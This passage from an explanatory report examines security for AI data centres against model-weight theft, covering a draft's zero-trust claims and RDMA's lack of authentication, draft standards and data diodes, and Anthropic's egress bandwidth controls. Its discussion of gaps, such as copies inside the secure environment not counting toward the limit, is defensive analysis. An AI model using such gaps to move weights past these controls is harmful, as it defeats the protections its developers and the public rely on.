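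The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which followed in July, extends this work to AI data centres. It discusses RDMA only in terms of performance. It mentions rate-limited gateways for some high-security sites but gives no figure for the limit, and it recommends monitoring communication patterns between processes for signs of attack.

The draft also recommends zero trust, the principle that a system should authenticate and authorise every request, even from inside the network. According to the draft, this stops an attacker from stealing a model even after one component has been compromised. That claim is too strong for a cluster that uses ordinary RDMA, because the RNIC does no authentication once a connection is open. Packet checks in a DPU or switch would be closer to zero trust, but would not stop a hijacked job from using its normal connections.

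Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centres lack established standards, but several are now in development. For a July 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 overlay, and a framework from its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites for running finished models, divided internally by strict partitions and data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only. This design would be hard to apply to training, where every machine both sends and receives gradients. Even a one-way RDMA write over a reliable connection needs acknowledgments to travel back, and a diode would block them.

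### What laboratories disclose

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its model weights. It listed them among more than 100 security controls, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to weights and a list of the programs that staff computers may run. The measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In the accompanying report, Anthropic cautioned that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect.

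Anthropic does not give a figure for the bandwidth limit in its announcement, so an outsider cannot calculate how long it would take to copy 2 TB out. It describes the limit as applying at the edge of the secure environment, so a copy between machines inside that environment would not count toward it. Anthropic also does not say whether it uses partitions, IMEX channels or DPU rules to separate jobs on its internal networks.

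The SL5 draft sets out what a laboratory should build by 2028 or 2029, so it is not evidence of how Anthropic's or OpenAI's training network works today. It acknowledges contributions from security staff at both companies, but states that contributors do not necessarily endorse its contents.
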